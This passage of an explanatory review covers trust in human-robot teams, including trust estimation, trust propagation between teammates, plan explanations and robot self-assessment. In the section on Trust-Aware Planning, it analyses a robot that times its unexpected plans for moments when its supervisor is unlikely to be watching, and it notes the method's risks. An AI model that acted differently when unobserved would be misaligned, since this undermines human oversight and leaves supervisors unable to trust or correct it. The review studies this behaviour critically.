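With the earlier values for clean linen, a success gains 10 and a failure loses 5, so the extra delegations would bring a net gain of 124 − 68 = 56. With a routine sample, a failure loses 40, and the same delegations would bring a net loss of 420. These figures assume that agents would behave the same way whatever the stakes, and that a task is worth nothing if nobody else does it. They still suggest that a nurse should not take the first result as advice about blood samples.

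### How accurate was the agents' trust?

Poor estimates of competence may also have held back the selective agents. The researchers' case for the beta distribution is that it becomes accurate after a small number of observations, with an error of at most 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* of them. To get this bound, they assume that an agent with competence *x* succeeds in exactly *nx* of its *n* tasks. The estimate is then (*nx* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which differs from *x* by

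(1 − 2*x*)/(*n* + 2).

This is largest when *x* is 0 or 1, which gives the bound.

The bound doesn't account for luck in an agent's record. An agent with a competence of 0.5 should succeed five times in ten, and the formula then gives an error of 0. But the agent has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least eight times. With eight successes, the estimate is 9/12, or 0.75, so the error is 0.25, three times the supposed maximum of 1/12. The typical error after ten observations is about 0.13. It also shrinks more slowly than the bound implies, and halving it takes about four times as many observations.

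The third experiment suggests that such errors mattered. Every agent had a competence of either 0.4 or 0.9, so with perfect estimates the most selective agents, which used a threshold of 0.75, would have delegated only to the better partners. About 90% of their delegated tasks should then have succeeded, but only 78% did. If success depended only on the partner's competence, these agents gave about a quarter of their delegated tasks to weak partners.

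Observers could also mistake a failure for a success. For example, an agent might put down a green block when it meant to put down a blue one. If the green block met another part of the agent's goal, such as being light, the observers counted the move as correct.

A high threshold also makes it harder to find good partners. A stranger with no record gets an estimate of 1/2, so an agent with a threshold of 0.75 will not deal with it. Under the formula, the agent would first have to see the stranger succeed three times in a row. The experiments therefore compared ways of using imperfect estimates, and they may understate the benefit of accurate trust.

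### The 2024 follow-up

Sapienza and Falcone, in *Exploring the Dynamics of Learned, Pre-existing, and Partial Knowledge in Dependence Networks*, used a larger network, with 30 agents and 125 blocks, and made delegation cost money. Each agent began with 10 units of money, paid others for help and earned money by helping them. Whenever an agent completed a goal, it received a new one.

Less selective agents again completed more goals, but they paid for it:

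| Threshold | Goals completed | Money at the end | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.41 | 7.63 | 11.04 |
| 0.5 | 3.22 | 9.20 | 12.42 |
| 0.75 | 2.31 | 13.17 | 15.48 |

The least selective agents completed 48% more goals than the most selective and ended with 42% less money. The most selective agents have the highest sum in the last column, but that sum treats a goal as worth one unit of money. The middle threshold is best if a goal is worth between about 4.4 and 8.3 units, and the lowest is best if it is worth more. The most valuable block cost 5 units, so it is not obvious which threshold is best.

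Some agents had a training period in which they learned about one another's competence. The least selective agents spent 9.94 units with training and 11.04 without it. The researchers interpret such differences as what untrained agents spend on learning whom to trust. But the trained agents also completed slightly fewer goals (3.25 instead of 3.41), so they may have spent less partly because they did less.

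In another test, some agents could see only part of the world, and so knew fewer possible partners and fewer blocks. When half of the agents had this limitation, the average numbers of goals completed were:

| How much the limited half could see | Limited half | Fully informed half | All agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.85 | 3.52 | 2.19 |
| 50% | 1.81 | 3.14 | 2.48 |
| 75% | 2.35 | 3.00 | 2.68 |

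The informed agents benefited from the others' ignorance because it left them more blocks. Their gain was much smaller than the others' loss, so the network as a whole completed fewer goals.

The sum of goals and money is misleading here. Agents that could see a quarter of the world scored 12.65, while fully informed agents scored 11.73. The poorly informed agents had kept their money because they could find so few partners to spend it on.

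### Is it better to be needed than trusted?

In the 2023 experiments, Falcone and Sapienza compared agents that were more or less selective about their partners, which concerns how an agent trusts. They conclude that, in a world like the one they studied, an agent gains more from having skills and resources that others need than from seeming trustworthy. The experiments did not test this, because that would require comparing agents with different reputations and, separately, agents whose skills were more or less in demand.

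Sapienza and Falcone's follow-up comes closer to testing whether being trusted pays, and unlike the earlier study, it suggests that it does. They compared the 15 most competent agents with the 15 least competent. Without training, the more competent agents completed more goals on average (3.48 against 2.50) and earned nearly twice as much from helping others (10.59 units against 5.58). Trustworthiness in this simulation depended only on competence, so the difference in goals may partly reflect how good the agents were at their own tasks. The extra income is better evidence that trust pays, because it came from agents that chose them as partners. After training, when agents knew more about one another, the more competent half received about three times as many requests as the other half, up from 2.2 times.

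The 2023 results also do not show that a network would do better if all its agents were less selective. In each run, agents with different thresholds competed for the same blocks. If each combination of shape, colour and weight occurred once, there were only eight blue blocks, so at most four of the six agents could build the stack. The least selective agents may therefore have succeeded partly by taking blocks before agents that waited for better partners could use them.

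The small network made waiting worse because an agent had only five possible partners, and a strict threshold could exclude all of them. In early trials, the researchers also found that giving each agent fewer blocks favoured dependence over trust even more. The balance between the two therefore depends on how scarce the designers make partners and resources.

No agent in either simulation was malicious. An agent might refuse a request or fail at a task, but it never agreed to an exchange and then withheld its half. A threshold on competence does not protect against a skilled cheat. If some agents had cheated, those that dealt with almost anyone would probably have suffered most. The agents could also lack information, but the researchers left the effects of false beliefs about dependence for later work. So neither simulation tests what happens when Carl misleads Ana about the pharmacy robot.

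No humans took part in these simulations. The "human" agents followed the same rules as the "robots" and differed only in the shapes they could move. Their threshold stayed fixed however badly they needed help, and the simulations did not model frustration with a partner that kept failing. A nurse with no porter on shift might lower her standards, or she might stop using an unreliable robot and leave the sample for the next shift.

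## Trust in teams of several people and robots

Every agent in the simulations of dependence networks was a program, but real teams also include people, who talk to one another about the machines. A team of two nurses, a porter and two robots has 20 possible one-way trust relations (5 × 4), each of which can differ from task to task. According to *Distributed dynamic team trust in human, artificial intelligence, and robot teaming*, traditional measures cover one user's trust in one machine, although people's trust in a machine and their trust in one another affect each other.

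In a virtual search-and-rescue task with 23 teams, people lost trust in an unreliable robot but not in each other. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) proposes shifting from repairing trust to "satisficing", or aiming for a level of trust that is good enough.

### Finding where a team needs trust

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues published a method called interdependence analysis in 2014. A designer splits the team's work into tasks and records in a table the capacities each task requires, who could perform it, and whether a teammate's support would be impossible, helpful or necessary. In 2021, Johnson and Bradshaw extended the table to include trust, but only trust in whoever performs the task.

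Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024), in *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)*, replaced that single entry with three questions. These largely follow Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory and ask whether the performer can do the task, whether it will, and whether outside conditions, including rules and permissions, allow it. The designer answers yes or no to each question for the human alone, the machine alone and the two together, and a single "no" rules that option out.

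Here are two tasks for the delivery robot, carrying a routine sample at visiting time:

| Task | Performer | Can? | Will? | Conditions allow? | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor trip | Porter alone | Yes | No, he has more urgent work | Yes | No |
| | Robot alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | Both together | Yes | No, he sees no point | Yes | No |
| Lift ride | Porter alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
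| | Robot alone | Yes | Yes | No, the hospital forbids it at this hour | No |
| | Both together | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the corridor, the robot has to travel alone, so the nurse needs to judge how well it drives without help. In the lift, the porter can carry the sample himself, with or without the robot's help, or ride with the robot. If they ride together, the porter has to trust the robot to wait for his signal, and the robot needs an estimate of whether he will turn up. The arrangement the team chooses therefore determines which judgements of trust it has to make.

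Willingness can depend on the role as well as the task. The porter will ride with the robot in the lift but not walk beside it in the corridor. Centeio Jorge et al. similarly describe a person who would carry a heavy object with a robot but prefer to carry a light one alone.

A yes-or-no answer leaves out details such as the success rate. The designer has to decide whether an 80% success rate counts as "can", and the answer should differ between clean linen and a blood sample. Two participants in the evaluation asked for finer answers. Centeio Jorge and colleagues kept the simple ones to save effort, after people who tried an earlier version with 24 cells per task, compared with nine now, found it overwhelming. The current version also does not recommend any of the feasible arrangements, and some participants wanted a criterion for choosing among them.

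The evaluation consisted of two interviews with pairs of researchers and one focus group of two firefighters and three researchers. The focus group filled in the table for a firefighting robot, agreed on the result and found it useful for planning. But they had trouble with the roles, such as deciding whether a firefighter who steers the robot from a tablet is performing the task, supporting the robot or sharing the work. Nobody has yet compared teams designed with the table to teams designed without it.

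### Does working together improve calibration?

Johnson and Bradshaw also argue that interdependence helps people judge a machine's trustworthiness. Verhagen, Marcu and colleagues, in *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration in Human-Machine Teams*, tested this with 80 people. Each worked with one virtual agent, RescueBot, to clear obstacles and carry victims to safety. The researchers divided them into four groups of 20:

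- *Complete independence:* the person and RescueBot could each do everything alone.
- *Complementary independence:* only RescueBot could clear obstacles, and only the person could rescue victims.
- *Optional interdependence:* each could work alone, but they were four times faster together.
- *Required interdependence:* they had to do everything together.

Heavy rain fell three times, and anyone caught outside lost ten points. RescueBot correctly advised people to take shelter before the first and third downpours. Before the second, it wrongly told them to carry on, and afterwards it explained the mistake and apologized. After each downpour, participants rated their trust on eight items, from 1 to 5.

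The researchers compared these ratings with RescueBot's running record, which was 100% correct after the first piece of advice, 50% after the second and 67% after the third:

| Group | Trust after 1st advice | After 2nd (wrong) | After 3rd | Correlation of trust with record | Followed the wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete independence | 3.91 | 3.24 | 3.69 | 0.42 | 12 of 20 |
| Complementary independence | 3.87 | 3.31 | 3.64 | 0.40 | 15 of 20 |
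| Optional interdependence | 4.19 | 3.13 | 3.53 | 0.60 | 15 of 20 |
| Required interdependence | 4.14 | 3.01 | 3.73 | 0.69 | 18 of 20 |

(The last column follows from the reported rates of appropriate reliance.)

Trust stayed significantly below its starting level in the two groups that worked jointly, while the remaining gap in the other two was not significant. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that joint work made trust more accurately calibrated, because trust followed the robot's record most closely in the joint groups.

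The evidence for this is weak. The study did not test whether the correlations differed. If we treat the 60 ratings in each group as independent, which they are not, chance could easily explain the gap between 0.60 and 0.42, though less easily the gap between 0.69 and 0.42. The correlation also shows only that trust fell after the error and partly recovered, not that the ratings were at the right level. The group with required interdependence had "not recovered", but it finished with the highest trust of the four groups because it had started higher.

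Bad luck with the rain may also explain part of the result. More people in the joint groups seem to have followed the wrong advice, which put them at risk of losing points. The groups did not differ significantly in how many people the rain injured, but with 20 people in each, the experiment could have missed a real difference. The error was also in weather advice, which RescueBot gave in the same way to every group. An error in the joint work itself, such as RescueBot dropping its end of a stretcher, would test the theory more directly.

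The experiment found no effect of interdependence on reliance. People in all four groups made the appropriate choice about 60% of the time.

### How trust passes from person to person

People often form an opinion of a robot they have never worked with based on a colleague's experience with it. Guo, Yang and Shi's Trust Inference and Propagation (*TIP*) model describes this process. Kalluri calls it the first mathematical framework for teams with several people and several robots.

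The model extends the beta distribution that Guo and Yang used for one person and one robot. Ana's trust is again *α*/(*α* + *β*), where the successes she sees add to *α* and the failures to *β*. A report from Ben changes these counts according to how far his trust differs from hers. If Ana's trust in the robot is *p*, Ben's is *q* and Ana's trust in Ben is *t*, then

- if *q* is higher than *p*, *α* rises by *w* × *t* × (*q* − *p*);
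- if *q* is lower than *p*, *β* rises by *v* × *t* × (*p* − *q*).

The weights *w* and *v* describe how strongly Ana responds to good and bad reports. If Ben agrees with her exactly, his report changes nothing.

Suppose Ana's counts for the lift are 3 and 2, so her trust is 0.6. Ben reports a trust of 0.9, Ana's trust in Ben is 0.8, and *w* is 5. Then *α* rises by 5 × 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 1.2, and her trust becomes 4.2/6.2, or 0.68. If her trust in Ben were only 0.2, the same report would raise her trust from 0.6 to only 0.62.

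Guo and his co-authors tested the model with 15 pairs of people, each pair searching for threats with two drones. The model fitted their trust ratings significantly better than a baseline model. This supports the idea that people consider their teammates' opinions. But the researchers measured the fit on the same ratings they had used to set the model's parameters, and didn't test its predictions on new ones. Extra parameters for a teammate's reports can only improve that kind of fit.

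Under this rule, Ana also accepts Ben's number at face value. A porter who unfairly criticizes a rival robot to make himself more useful would lower her trust in the robot as much as an honest witness would, until she came to trust him less.

### Discounting along a chain

Subjective logic, which the computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed, handles second-hand trust differently. It divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Uncertainty is the part for which the person has no evidence either way.

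To find out what Ben's opinion is worth to Ana, the logic multiplies his belief and his disbelief by her belief that he is a good source. Everything else becomes uncertainty. If Ana trusts Ben at 0.9 and he trusts the robot at 0.8, her belief in the robot is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The size of the uncertainty depends on what Ben thinks about the other 0.2:

| Ben's opinion of the robot | Ana's belief | Ana's disbelief | Ana's uncertainty |
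|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 belief, 0.2 uncertainty | 0.72 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 belief, 0.2 disbelief | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

The 0.28 is Ana's uncertainty, not the robot's chance of failure, so 0.72 is not its chance of success either. If Ben is a poor judge of robots, Ana knows less about the robot, but the robot is no more likely to get stuck. To decide, she can split the uncertainty evenly between success and failure, which gives an estimated chance of success of 0.86 in the first case and 0.77 in the second. Both figures are high enough for clean linen (threshold 0.67) but not for a routine sample (0.90).

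Belief shrinks with each person added to the chain. If Carl trusts Ana at 0.9 and knows about the robot only from her, his belief in the robot is 0.65. Reducing belief at each step is a cautious way to relax ONTrust's rule that trust does not automatically pass along a chain. Ana's 0.9 for Ben must also measure her trust in his judgment of robots, since he may be an excellent nurse but know very little about them.

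Both methods imply that people take more notice of teammates they trust more. *Trust Propagation in Multi-Operator Multi-Autonomy (MOMA) Teams* (2025) tested a similar idea with 64 people, who worked in pairs of friends or strangers over 15 sessions with two drones of varying reliability. Friends trusted each other much more than strangers did. Trust in the drones spread between teammates in both kinds of pair, but the amount did not differ significantly between friends and strangers.

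With only 32 pairs, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The result may also mean that people separate liking a friend from relying on her opinion of a drone. If so, a designer who used general trust in a teammate as *t* would overestimate how much friends influence each other.

### Hearing the same evidence twice

Suppose Ben has watched a robot take seven lift rides, all successful. Even if the robot succeeds only 80% of the time in that lift, the chance of seven successes in a row is 21%. Ben tells Ana and Carl what he saw. Carl later tells Ana that the robot has managed seven rides without trouble, and Ana does not realise that these are the same seven rides.

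If Ana trusts both men completely and starts with no evidence of her own, this is how her opinion changes:

| | Successes she counts | Belief | Uncertainty | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After hearing from Ben | 7 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| After hearing from Carl as well | 14 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.94 |

Before Carl spoke, her estimate was just below the 0.90 threshold for a routine sample, so she would have carried it herself. Now she sends it by lift, although she has learned nothing new about the robot, and loses an average of 5 units of value per ride.

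*TIP* has the same weakness, because its equations count a report again each time it is repeated. In the earlier example, Ben's report raised Ana's trust from 0.60 to 0.68. If he repeats it, her trust rises to 0.72, and a third report raises it to 0.74. With enough repetition, her trust approaches his own figure of 0.90 even if she hardly trusts him, because her trust in him affects only how fast her trust in the lift changes. The true figure for the lift is 0.80, so she ends up trusting it too much, as Ben does.

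Repetition can lower trust in the same way. If a colleague hears about one nurse's bad ride from three people, it may sound like three separate failures. Agreement within a team is therefore weak evidence that the team is right.

Team members can avoid counting the same ride twice by passing on their evidence along with their opinions. If Ben and Carl both say which rides their opinions are based on, Ana can count each ride once. A shared log of the robot's trips would let everyone on the ward do the same.

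### When one machine fails, do people distrust its neighbours?

A person's trust in one machine can also affect their trust in others. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* describes the theory of *system-wide trust*, in which people treat several aids as one, so an unreliable aid lowers trust in those near it. The alternative is *component-specific trust*, in which people judge each aid by its own record.

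*Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) describes a test in which 161 students each supervised four simulated drones that identified vehicles as friendly or enemy. The students could accept an identification or first look at a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds. All four drones were always right for some students, while for the rest one drone was right only 70% of the time. Half of the students learned each drone's accuracy beforehand and received feedback after every response, while the other half received neither.

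Without this information, students who had one faulty drone among their four gave all the drones similar trust ratings and checked them about equally often. With it, their ratings followed the drones' actual reliability more closely, but their performance improved only slightly. The faulty drone still seemed to worsen their results with the other three.

Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016), in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, give a more negative account of what seems to be the same experiment. They report that even with the information, students who had a faulty drone checked more, spent longer checking and rated the other drones as less trustworthy, although those were always right. The two accounts could both be true if informed students rated the reliable drones above the faulty one, but lower than they would have if all four had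 been perfect.

The informed students' results are the better evidence of spillover. Uninformed students could discover errors only by looking at the photographs, so they may have rated the drones alike because they did not know which one was faulty. That explanation does not fit the informed students, who received accuracy figures and feedback. However, they received both together, so the experiment cannot show which of the two helped.

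Averaging reliability across machines misleads people in the same way as averaging it across the corridor and the lift. The four drones were right 92.5% of the time overall. If they were delivery robots and a nurse assumed each was 92.5% reliable, she would send routine samples with all four, including the one that fails 30% of the time.

Spillover of distrust from one robot to another can be rational. Two robots of the same model probably run the same software, so if one misjudges the lift doors, a nurse has good reason to doubt the other, but she has no such reason if the first robot just has a damaged wheel. To know which case applies, she needs someone to tell her why the robot failed. Shaw suggests that people may find it easier to judge robots separately when they differ, and leaves this for later experiments.

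## Explanations and self-assessment from a robot's own knowledge

A robot can sometimes explain its own failures, because its software keeps records that its users never see. The delivery robot may store a map, a plan for the current trip, the conditions each action requires and its success rate in the lift. An explanation based on these records reaches the nurse in four steps, and each can go wrong:

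| Step | On the ward | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stores a plan and the facts behind it | Its map shows the short corridor as blocked | The map is out of date |
| A program selects some of the facts | It picks the blockage | It leaves out the fact she needs |
| The program puts them into words | "The short corridor is blocked, so I am going round" | The wording changes the meaning |
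| The nurse revises what she expects | She allows more time for the trip | She is so impressed that she trusts the robot in the lift too |

### Selecting facts from a stored plan

Ontologies can describe a robot's plans as well as people's trust. Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues (2025), in *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans*, built one for comparing two plans. In their example, a robot asked for a drink has one plan for bringing tea and another for bringing cola. The ontology records each plan's cost, expected duration and number of tasks. The tea plan has a cost of 27 and the cola plan 59, so the robot can infer that the tea plan has the lower cost.

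A program then removes the facts that both plans share, since these cannot explain a choice between them. The user can pick one of three levels of detail. The first level gives only the fact that tea is cheaper, while the third includes the figures. The ontology leaves designers to decide what makes a plan better. If they compare only cost and duration, the explanation will not help a nurse worried about spilled samples.

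Even after this selection, the text can be very long. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) recorded 18 runs of a robot arm and one person inspecting a tray of 12 computer drive cases. They generated a text comparing each pair of runs, and the 153 texts averaged 1,789 words at the most detailed level. A language model cut the average to 132 words, and the shorter versions scored as easier to read on a standard formula.

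To check that the short versions kept the meaning, the researchers compared how often each word appeared in the two texts, leaving out very common words. The average similarity was between 0.71 and 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match. This check misses some serious errors. For example, "the tea plan is cheaper than the cola plan" and "the cola plan is cheaper than the tea plan" contain the same words, so they would score 1.

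The robot also labelled each run as typical or atypical. For each quality, such as duration, it found the narrowest range that contained at least 68% of the runs. A run was typical if all its qualities fell within their ranges. A nurse could learn from such a label that the slow trip she just saw was unusual. But "typical" only means common, so a robot that often gets stuck would label those failures as typical.

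### The smallest correction that makes a plan make sense

An explanation also has to take account of what the listener already believes. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) calls an explanation given only in the robot's own terms a "soliloquy". Its alternative, model reconciliation, uses two models of the task, the robot's and the person's. A plan looks strange to the person when it is optimal in the robot's model but not in theirs. The robot therefore looks for the smallest set of corrections to the person's model that makes the plan optimal there too.

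Suppose the nurse knows three routes to the laboratory: the main corridor (3 minutes), radiology (4 minutes) and the outer corridor (6 minutes). The robot takes the outer corridor. It knows four things that she does not:

- A: the fire door in the main corridor is shut.
- B: radiology is closed to robots at night.
- C: a new passage has opened, which would take 5 minutes.
- D: the new passage has steps, which the robot cannot climb.

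| What the robot tells her | Fastest route in her updated model | Does its plan make sense? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Radiology | No |
| B | Main corridor | No |
| A and B | Outer corridor | Yes |
| A, B and C | New passage | No |
| A, B and D | Outer corridor | Yes |
| All four | Outer corridor | Yes |

The smallest complete explanation is A and B, but it fails if a colleague later tells her about the new passage. Adding D prevents this, so A, B and D are the smallest explanation that holds whatever else she learns.

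The smallest explanation may also leave out something a person needs for another decision. Chakraborti and his co-authors describe a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may fall over. Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso. For a person who knows none of this, the smallest explanation is that Fetch must tuck in its arm before moving. That makes sense of the plan, but she still does not know that the torso has to be low. If she raised it again and then moved the robot, it could fall over.

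There may be several equally small explanations, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites research in which people valued some of them more than others. The method also assumes that the robot knows the person's model, that the person can work out the best plan as well as the robot can, and that the robot's own model is correct. If the fire door is actually open, a successful explanation leads the nurse to share the robot's false belief about it.

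A follow-up by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, tested the idea on people. First, 22 participants played the robot and explained its routes by marking corrections on a teammate's map. Those with no limit on how much they could say tended to mark every difference between the maps, while most of those who had to be brief gave the smallest complete explanation.

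Another 27 people then judged whether a robot's routes were the best available. They gained 50 points for a right answer and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for each explanation they requested. Those who asked for explanations mostly answered correctly, and most participants strongly agreed that their trust had grown. This shows that people can understand corrections to a map, but not that their trust became more accurate, because the robot never proposed an impossible route and every participant could ask for explanations.

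The robot can also avoid explaining by doing what people expect, but its plan may then have a higher cost. In the same experiment, the robot's lowest-cost plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections to the person's map. The plans people expected needed no corrections but had a cost of 16.

### Choosing between the expected plan and the cheaper one

In *Trust-Aware Planning*, Zahra Zahedi and her co-authors let a robot make this choice repeatedly as trust changes. In their model, a person supervises the robot but watches it less often as her trust grows. If the robot follows the plan she expects, her trust rises by one level. If it follows a more efficient but unexpected plan while she isn't watching, she learns only that it reached its goal, and her trust rises. If she is watching, she may stop the robot, and her trust may fall.

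Suppose the expected trip costs 12, the cheaper trip costs 6, and a trip that she stops costs 20 in all. If she watches with probability *w* and always stops a plan that surprises her, the cheaper plan costs on average

(1 − *w*) × 6 + *w* × 20.

The values of *w* below are the researchers' estimates from people who took part in their experiment:

| Trust level | Chance that she watches | Average cost of the cheaper plan | Better choice |
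|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.72 | 16.1 | Expected plan (12) |
| 2 | 0.64 | 14.9 | Expected plan (12) |
| 3 | 0.52 | 13.3 | Expected plan (12) |
| 4 (highest) | 0.23 | 9.3 | Cheaper plan |

The robot should therefore follow the expected plan until her trust reaches the top level and then switch. If she catches it and her trust drops a level, it should follow the expected plan once to regain it. In the long run, its average penalty would be about 9.8 per trip instead of 12.

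An explanation could reduce the cost further. In this model, a lower-cost plan counts as an expected one if the robot explains it well enough. If an explanation has a cost of 2, the explained plan has a cost of 8 at every level of trust, which is lower than any other option in the table, so the robot would not need to wait until the nurse stopped watching.

Zahedi and her colleagues recruited 79 people to supervise a simulated robot for ten rounds. Participants could watch the robot or earn extra points by labelling images. The trust-aware robot and its supervisors had an average total cost of 156, compared with 3,170 when the robot always followed the expected plan. Trust in the trust-aware robot ended at 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.55 for a robot that chose plans at random and 0.39 for one that always chose the lower-cost plan.

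Almost all of the difference in cost came from the task the robot did when the person's trust was at its highest level, where the expected plan cost 500 and the cheaper one 19. The expected plans for the other three tasks cost 8, 12 and 17, so ten rounds of those would have cost at most 170, plus the time people spent watching. The researchers also excluded people who had watched three rounds or fewer, who may have included some of those who trusted the robot most.

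The method is risky if the robot's model is wrong, because the robot saves its surprising plans for when people are least likely to be watching. Zahedi and her colleagues assume that the model is correct. For a robot that is unsure of its model, they suggest heavily penalizing failures that nobody sees, so that the robot does not try to win complete trust.

### The medicine-bottle experiment

Some of a robot's knowledge is hard to put into words, such as how a bottle cap feels when the lock gives way. Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *A tale of two explanations*, compared explanations based on two kinds of knowledge. They recorded people opening three medicine bottles 64 times while wearing a glove with force sensors. From these recordings, the robot learned two representations:

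- *Symbolic:* a grammar of actions such as push, twist and pull, which gives the probability of each next step in a sequence.
- *Touch-based (haptic):* a neural network that predicts the next action from the forces on the gripper.

A third program combined the two representations. The robot tried to open each of five bottles 31 times, and the combined program did significantly better than either representation alone. Overall, the two representations did not differ significantly in performance.

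The researchers then divided 150 people into five groups. Everyone watched videos of the robot opening a bottle once and failing once. One group saw only the videos. Three also saw the robot's planned steps, the forces on its gripper, or both, as it worked. The last group read a short summary of the key actions at the end. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they trusted or believed that the robot could open a medicine bottle. They then watched a new attempt without explanations and predicted each next action from eight options. Edmonds and colleagues report these averages:

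| Explanation | Trust rating | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48% |
| Symbolic | 81.9 | 64% |
| Touch-based | 75.7 | 54% |
| Both | 82.6 | 64% |
| Text summary | 70.1 | 59% |

The symbolic and combined displays produced significantly more trust than no explanation or the text summary. The touch display did not differ significantly from no explanation. But on the bottle whose cap had to be pinched, the touch-based model outperformed the symbolic one. The explanation people trust most therefore need not come from a robot's best-performing part.

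The evidence for this contrast is limited, because trust ratings for the symbolic and touch displays did not differ significantly. Five groups also allow ten comparisons, which makes a chance finding more likely, so a strict correction would require *p* values below 0.005. The differences in trust (*p* = 0.019 to 0.030) would not meet that threshold, though the improvements in prediction would, both with the symbolic display (*p* = 0.004) and with both displays (*p* = 0.002).

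The text summary improved prediction accuracy by 11 percentage points over no explanation but did not raise trust. Prediction accuracy is better treated as a measure of understanding, because being able to predict a robot is not the same as trusting it, though Edmonds and colleagues treat it as a second measure of trust.

All five groups saw the robot succeed once and fail once, so the symbolic display raised trust even though the robot had the same record in every group. The researchers did not compare the trust ratings with the robot's actual success rate, so they cannot tell whether trust became more accurate.

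The effect of an explanation on trust may not last either. In *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2020) found that after people had watched the robot several times, those who had received an explanation no longer trusted it more than those who had not.

### Can a fluent explanation be false?

An explanation is faithful if it gives the robot's actual reasons for acting, even if those reasons include false beliefs about the world. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that refuses to open a drawer because it believes the drawer is already open. If the robot says so, the user can see that the drawer is shut and correct it. If the robot instead said that the drawer was stuck, the explanation might sound just as convincing but would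 hide the false belief.

Besch and her co-authors built their system for a robot arm on a wheelchair. When the user asks why the robot cannot do something, a language model looks up the reason in the robot's records, so it does not have to guess. It checks, in order, whether the records include that kind of object, whether the action is possible, whether the robot has located the object, and which condition is missing.

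The researchers tested the system on 40 situations, running each three times. It was right every time when the reason was that the robot had not located an object, and 79% of the time when a condition was missing. A similar vision-language model did considerably worse when given the questions and camera images without the robot's records. The images could not show, for example, that the robot had recorded a closed drawer as open.

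The language model still made some errors when it had access to the robot's records. The robot stored a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", and the model sometimes mistook it for a bag. A dictionary of unusual names raised accuracy for missing conditions from 79% to 92%. However, the researchers wrote the dictionary after looking at these failures and tested it on the same 11 situations, so it may help less with new ones.

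The user can correct the robot as well. If she says the drawer is closed, the system changes the robot's record. This helps if she is right, but if she is mistaken, the robot will act on her error. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) also describes a system in which either side can correct the other, and proposes an experiment to test whether both models become more accurate.

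Designers can test an explanation's faithfulness by changing the fact it mentions. If a delivery robot says it took the outer corridor because a fire door was shut, they can mark the door as open in its map and run the planner again with everything else unchanged. If the robot still chooses the outer corridor, the shut door was not the deciding reason.

This is harder with a neural network, which may not store its reasons as separate facts. The touch display in the medicine-bottle experiment showed the real forces on the gripper, but not how the network used them to choose an action.

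### What the 2026 joint statement proposes

Software agents that run on language models have similar problems. In November 2026, the speakers and panelists at a summit in Crete published a joint statement on them. *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* (Tzitzikas, Ntarmos and colleagues, 2026) argues that ontologies and knowledge graphs should add structure and reliability to an agent's memory. A knowledge graph is a collection of linked facts, such as "the laboratory is on floor 3".

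The statement recommends that an agent store the source and time of every fact and look for new evidence before using a fact in which it has low confidence. The agent should reject updates that contradict its ontology, although consistent facts can still be false. It should also record what it knows to be untrue, because most knowledge graphs treat a missing fact as unknown rather than false. For example, if the graph has no record that the robot can climb steps, the program cannot infer that the robot is unable to climb them.

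The statement reports no experiments of its own. The studies of robots test some of its ideas, but only in part:

| Proposal | Closest test |
|---|---|
| Ontologies should support explanations | Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues produced shorter, more readable texts, but checked their meaning only by counting words |
| Language models should draw on explicit records | Besch and colleagues found that a robot's records made explanations more accurate |
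| People should be able to correct agents | The experimenters corrected the wheelchair robot in a demonstration, without a user study |
| Facts should carry a source, a time and a level of confidence | None of these experiments tested this |

Tzitzikas and colleagues also list how to evaluate explanations reproducibly as an open question.

### How well can a robot judge itself?

A robot can also help a person by reporting how likely it is to succeed. It can base this estimate on its record in similar conditions or on the confidence score of one of its programs. It can also check in advance for problems that would stop its plan. LeMasurier (2024) compared a robot system that predicted and explained problems with one that explained them only after a failure. People trusted the first system more and found its explanations clearer and better timed.

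A self-assessment is useful only if it is accurate and separates good prospects from bad ones. Suppose the nurse has 100 routine samples to send by lift. With the same values as before (10 for a success, a loss of 40 for a failure and 5 for carrying by hand), she uses the robot only if its stated chance of success is above 90%:

| What the robot says | Actual success rate | Total value |
|---|---|---|
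| 80% for every ride | 80% | 500 |
| 95% for half of the rides, 65% for the rest | 95% and 65% | 625 |
| 95% for half of the rides, 65% for the rest | 85% and 75% | 375 |

The first robot is perfectly calibrated, but the nurse still carries every sample by hand, as she would have without its estimates. The second helps her pick the good rides. The third is overconfident about the rides she chooses, and she would do better to ignore it.

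The hospital can check the robot's self-assessment by counting failures among the rides the robot rates as 95% likely to succeed. In 50 such rides, the hospital should see two or three failures if the rating is right, but seven or eight if the true success rate is 85%.

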